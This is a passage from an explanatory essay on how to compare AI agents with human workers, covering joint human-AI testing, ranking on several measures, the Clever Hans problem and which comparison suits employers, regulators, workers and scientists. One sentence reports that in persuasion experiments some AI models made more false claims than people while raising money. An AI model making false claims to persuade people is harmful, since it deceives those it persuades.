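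The loss of 0.35 is probably somewhat exaggerated, because taking the better of two measured averages favors whichever had good luck. If a person and an AI are equally good and each average comes from 30 results, the higher one will be about 0.1 standard deviations too high on average. An employer also doesn't know in advance which of the two will turn out better. Vaccaro and colleagues add that their average mixes speed, accuracy and creativity, and that they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated review. They found better results where people and AI divided the work, which fits the earlier example of an insurance claim where the agent does eight steps and the worker does two. But this finding was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

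*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) found that people using an AI coding assistant solved a larger share of programming tasks than people or an AI model alone. Forty-five computer-science students and recent graduates were each given four tasks, two with the assistant and two without. They solved 28 of 90 tasks with the assistant and 17 of 90 without it. Claude Sonnet 4 alone solved 0.67% of a larger set built from the same templates.

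The researchers had kept only templates on which AI almost always failed, so people were bound to be the stronger partner. The gain is therefore what one would expect from the 2024 review. The researchers also used models from mid-2025, and they acknowledge that later models may no longer need help with these tasks.

*Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recounts how Kasparov, after losing to a computer at chess, promoted "centaurs", teams of a person and a chess program. At first the person handled strategy and the program tactics, but as programs improved, the person's job increasingly became quality control. An employer who finds that accountants improve on an agent's work should therefore probably repeat the test with each new model.

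### Scoring the centaur

Some researchers want joint performance to become a standard part of AI testing. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve tasks together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, similarly argue that because benchmarks steer development, testing AI alone against people alone encourages companies to build replacements for workers. Such tests also give no credit for asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping a user learn.

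They add that some dangers appear only when people and AI work together. When researchers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they are already testing a person working with an AI.

Kulveit and colleagues cite mixed results on how well people and AI work together. In one study, people and AI together judged the quality of systematic reviews with 89 to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. In another, non-experts produced work closer to experts' quality when they used a language model as a sounding board, but experts did worse when the model wrote for them. Other research found that adding an AI teammate often reduces communication and trust. Joint performance is therefore hard to predict from solo scores, which is a good reason to measure it directly.

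*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found that on five of seven work tasks, the model that did the task best was not the one whose advice most helped a weaker AI model do it. On three tasks, the weaker model did best with no advice. AI judges scored the results, and people might respond differently from the AI models in the study.

People may also rank differently when they work with AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann analyzed data on 667 people and found that skill at working with AI is distinct from skill at solving problems alone. An agent that outscores most unaided programmers could therefore lose to many of the same people once they have AI, and those who beat it would not necessarily be the ones who were best without AI.

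Kulveit and colleagues propose a first test using real problems from open-source software. Programmers would work alone, with an AI in real time, or with an AI in turns, and the AI would also work alone. A test without AI before and after would show whether the programmers had learned anything. The project page for centaur evaluations, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, writes the result as

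$$Y = f(K, L),$$

where $Y$ is performance, $K$ is the computing budget and $L$ is minutes of human time. Setting $K$ to zero gives the person alone, and setting $L$ to zero gives the AI alone. Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks alone, 80% with ten minutes of help per task and 82% with twenty. The first ten minutes add two percentage points each and the next ten add only 0.2 each, so an employer might well stop at ten. Nobody could work this out from the agent's percentile. The lab is still preparing its own evaluations.

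Testing people and AI together is slow and expensive, and results vary with the participants' skill. Kulveit and colleagues suggest screening models with cheap tests of the AI alone, then using simulated users during development and real people before deployment. They concede that simulated users probably don't get tired or biased in the ways real ones do. They also want to keep testing AI alone, especially for systems such as self-driving cars.

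The claim about incentives is plausible, but it is hard to estimate how large the effect is. Companies can make a lot of money by selling software that replaces paid labor, and would presumably try to do so even if every benchmark included a person.

### Ann beats Ben, Ben beats the agent

"Surpass" suggests a single ranking, but work can be good in several ways. Here are the ranks of two translators and an agent:

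| | Quality | Speed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Ben | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Agent | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose we compare two human translators, Ann and Ben, with an AI agent on quality, speed and reliability. Ann beats Ben on quality and speed, Ben beats the agent on quality and reliability, and the agent beats Ann on speed and reliability. Each beats one rival on two of the three measures and loses to the other on two, so there is no overall winner, and the choice depends on what the translation is for. A news agency might choose the agent for its speed, and a publisher of poetry might choose Ann for the quality of her work.

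*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) recommends describing AI systems with profiles instead of rankings. One model might be more accurate than another but more easily swayed by a user who is wrong. A profile shows both differences, but a client still has to choose one candidate.

The objection doesn't apply when one side is better on every measure that matters. In Mercor's study, Claude Opus 5 was more accurate, faster and cheaper than the accountants, so it would have come out ahead however those three were weighted. In the persuasion experiments, the AI raised more money, but some models made more false claims than people did, so whether those models surpassed the canvassers depends on how much a charity values truthfulness.

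### Ten million pages

Some of the most useful tasks for an agent are ones no person could do. Reading ten million pages at two minutes each would take one person about 170 working years. No human score exists for that task, and saying that the agent has surpassed most people at it is true but useless. Brynjolfsson (2022) points out in *The Turing Trap* that many of the most powerful AI systems are not human-like. If benchmarks move towards formerly impossible work, as Mercor recommends, more of them will lack a human score.

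Researchers can still compare people and agents on parts of such a task. They could draw 200 pages at random, have people and the agent look for relevant facts, and compare their error rates. This wouldn't test whether the agent can notice that page 12 contradicts page nine million, so researchers could also plant some contradictions and count how many it finds. They could also compare the agent with what organizations do now, such as searching for keywords and reading a few hundred of the results. Because the agent would replace that process, it is a better standard than a hypothetical person who reads for 170 years.

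### Clever Hans and the floating toy

Equal scores don't always mean equal ability. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans was reading people's expressions, because he failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* and recommends that AI researchers design similar controls, vary the test items, study how a system gets its answers and analyze its errors.

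Mitchell's group gave three AI models and a group of people grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, each built around a simple idea such as inside and outside, and asked for the rule behind each answer. When their answers were right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. One model's rule relied on numbers that people never saw, which stood for colors in the model's version of the puzzle.

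Differences of this size could reverse a comparison. If a model solved 80% of such puzzles and people solved 70%, the model would be ahead. But if only correct answers that used the intended rule counted, people would be ahead, 63% to 56%. A model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons would also be more likely to fail on a new kind of puzzle.

Low scores can mislead too. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it does on a particular test (performance). For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall. Yet they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity.

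Firestone recommends giving machines the same limits as people, giving people the same limits as machines, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. For example, an image program that had to pick from a fixed list of labels called a pattern of bars and swirls a "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd. When researchers made people pick from such labels too, the people agreed with the program more often than chance would predict. In a more recent case, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its reasoning.

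A system's defenders could use this distinction to excuse any failure by blaming the test. Firestone proposes removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. For example, chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers taught sign language to one of them. He learned some words but never mastered the grammar, which suggests that the difficulty wasn't just his vocal tract.

The same skepticism should apply to human performance. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do. People in Mitchell's study also missed the intended rule in about a tenth of their correct answers.

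For someone who just wants a finished tax return, performance matters most, but competence becomes important when the next return differs from the ones in the test.

### Why keep the human yardstick

Human scores make AI scores easier to interpret. Without them, readers of the tax studies can't tell whether GPT-6 did very badly or better than they could have done.

The comparison also matters for planning. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* concedes that "human-level intelligence" is hard to define but argues that people should keep asking when computers will reach it, because the answer affects how to prepare. A government trying to anticipate job losses needs to know where an agent can do the work without the worker, which joint scores alone don't show.

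Many faults in past comparisons can be fixed. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that rigorous comparisons support accurate claims about what algorithms can do. Paying people properly, testing more of them and checking the answer key would have fixed much of what was wrong with the SuperGLUE baselines. But even with better baselines, comparing AI agents with all adults won't be informative for specialized skills.

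Centaur evaluations, which score a person and an AI working together, need human baselines too. Without scores for the person alone and the AI alone, researchers can't tell whether a joint score reflects the person or the AI. Fewer than one in ten of the comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* had all three scores.

### Who is asking

The right test depends on the decision it is for:

| Who is asking | A better question | Is "better than most humans" the right test? |
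|---|---|---|
| Employer or client | Does it meet the required standard at a lower total cost? | Usually not |
| Regulator | What can it do without supervision? | Rarely |
| Worker | Which parts of the job will change? | No |
| Scientist | Which ability does the test measure? | Yes, for claims about how a system ranks among people |
| Person who would otherwise do the task herself | Would it do this better than I would? | Yes, if the comparison is with people like her |

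An employer can benefit from an agent that has surpassed nobody. Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a freelancer if the work isn't good enough. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the freelancer charges $F$, and one attempt costs $c$ to run and $r$ to review, the client saves money on average when

$$c + r < pF.$$

An agent can be worth trying even if it usually fails. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 succeeded 15.8% of the time, and the average freelance project cost $633. At those figures, trying the agent first would save money on average if running it and reviewing its work together cost less than $100 per project. This assumes that the client notices bad work and can accept the delay. Conversely, an agent that beats most professionals is no use to a hospital if it, like most of them, falls below the hospital's standard.

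A regulator has to consider scale. An agent that can break into only one computer network in a hundred may be worse than most professional hackers, but if it tried 10,000 networks, it would still break into about 100. The regulator also needs to know what ordinary people could do with the agent's help, which requires testing people while they use it.

Even where ordinary people set the standard, beating most of them can be the wrong requirement. Suppose that 90 of 100 drivers never crash and the other ten cause 20 crashes a year. A self-driving car that crashes once every ten years is a worse driver than 90 of them, but if all 100 people switched to such cars, there would be ten crashes a year instead of 20.

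A tax preparer who learns that an agent outscores most of her colleagues still doesn't know which parts of her job she will keep. She needs results for each kind of work, done with and without AI, and some idea of whether using the agent will improve or erode her skills. Her pay could also fall before the agent is better than anyone, as happened to some freelancers.

A scientist first has to establish what a test measures, using controls like Pfungst's. After that, claiming that a system reasons better than most adults requires comparing it with a representative sample of adults.

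A tenant with a lease to read and no lawyer has the simplest use for a percentile. If an agent reads leases better than 70% of such tenants, and she doesn't know how she compares with the others, there is a 70% chance that it reads leases better than she does.
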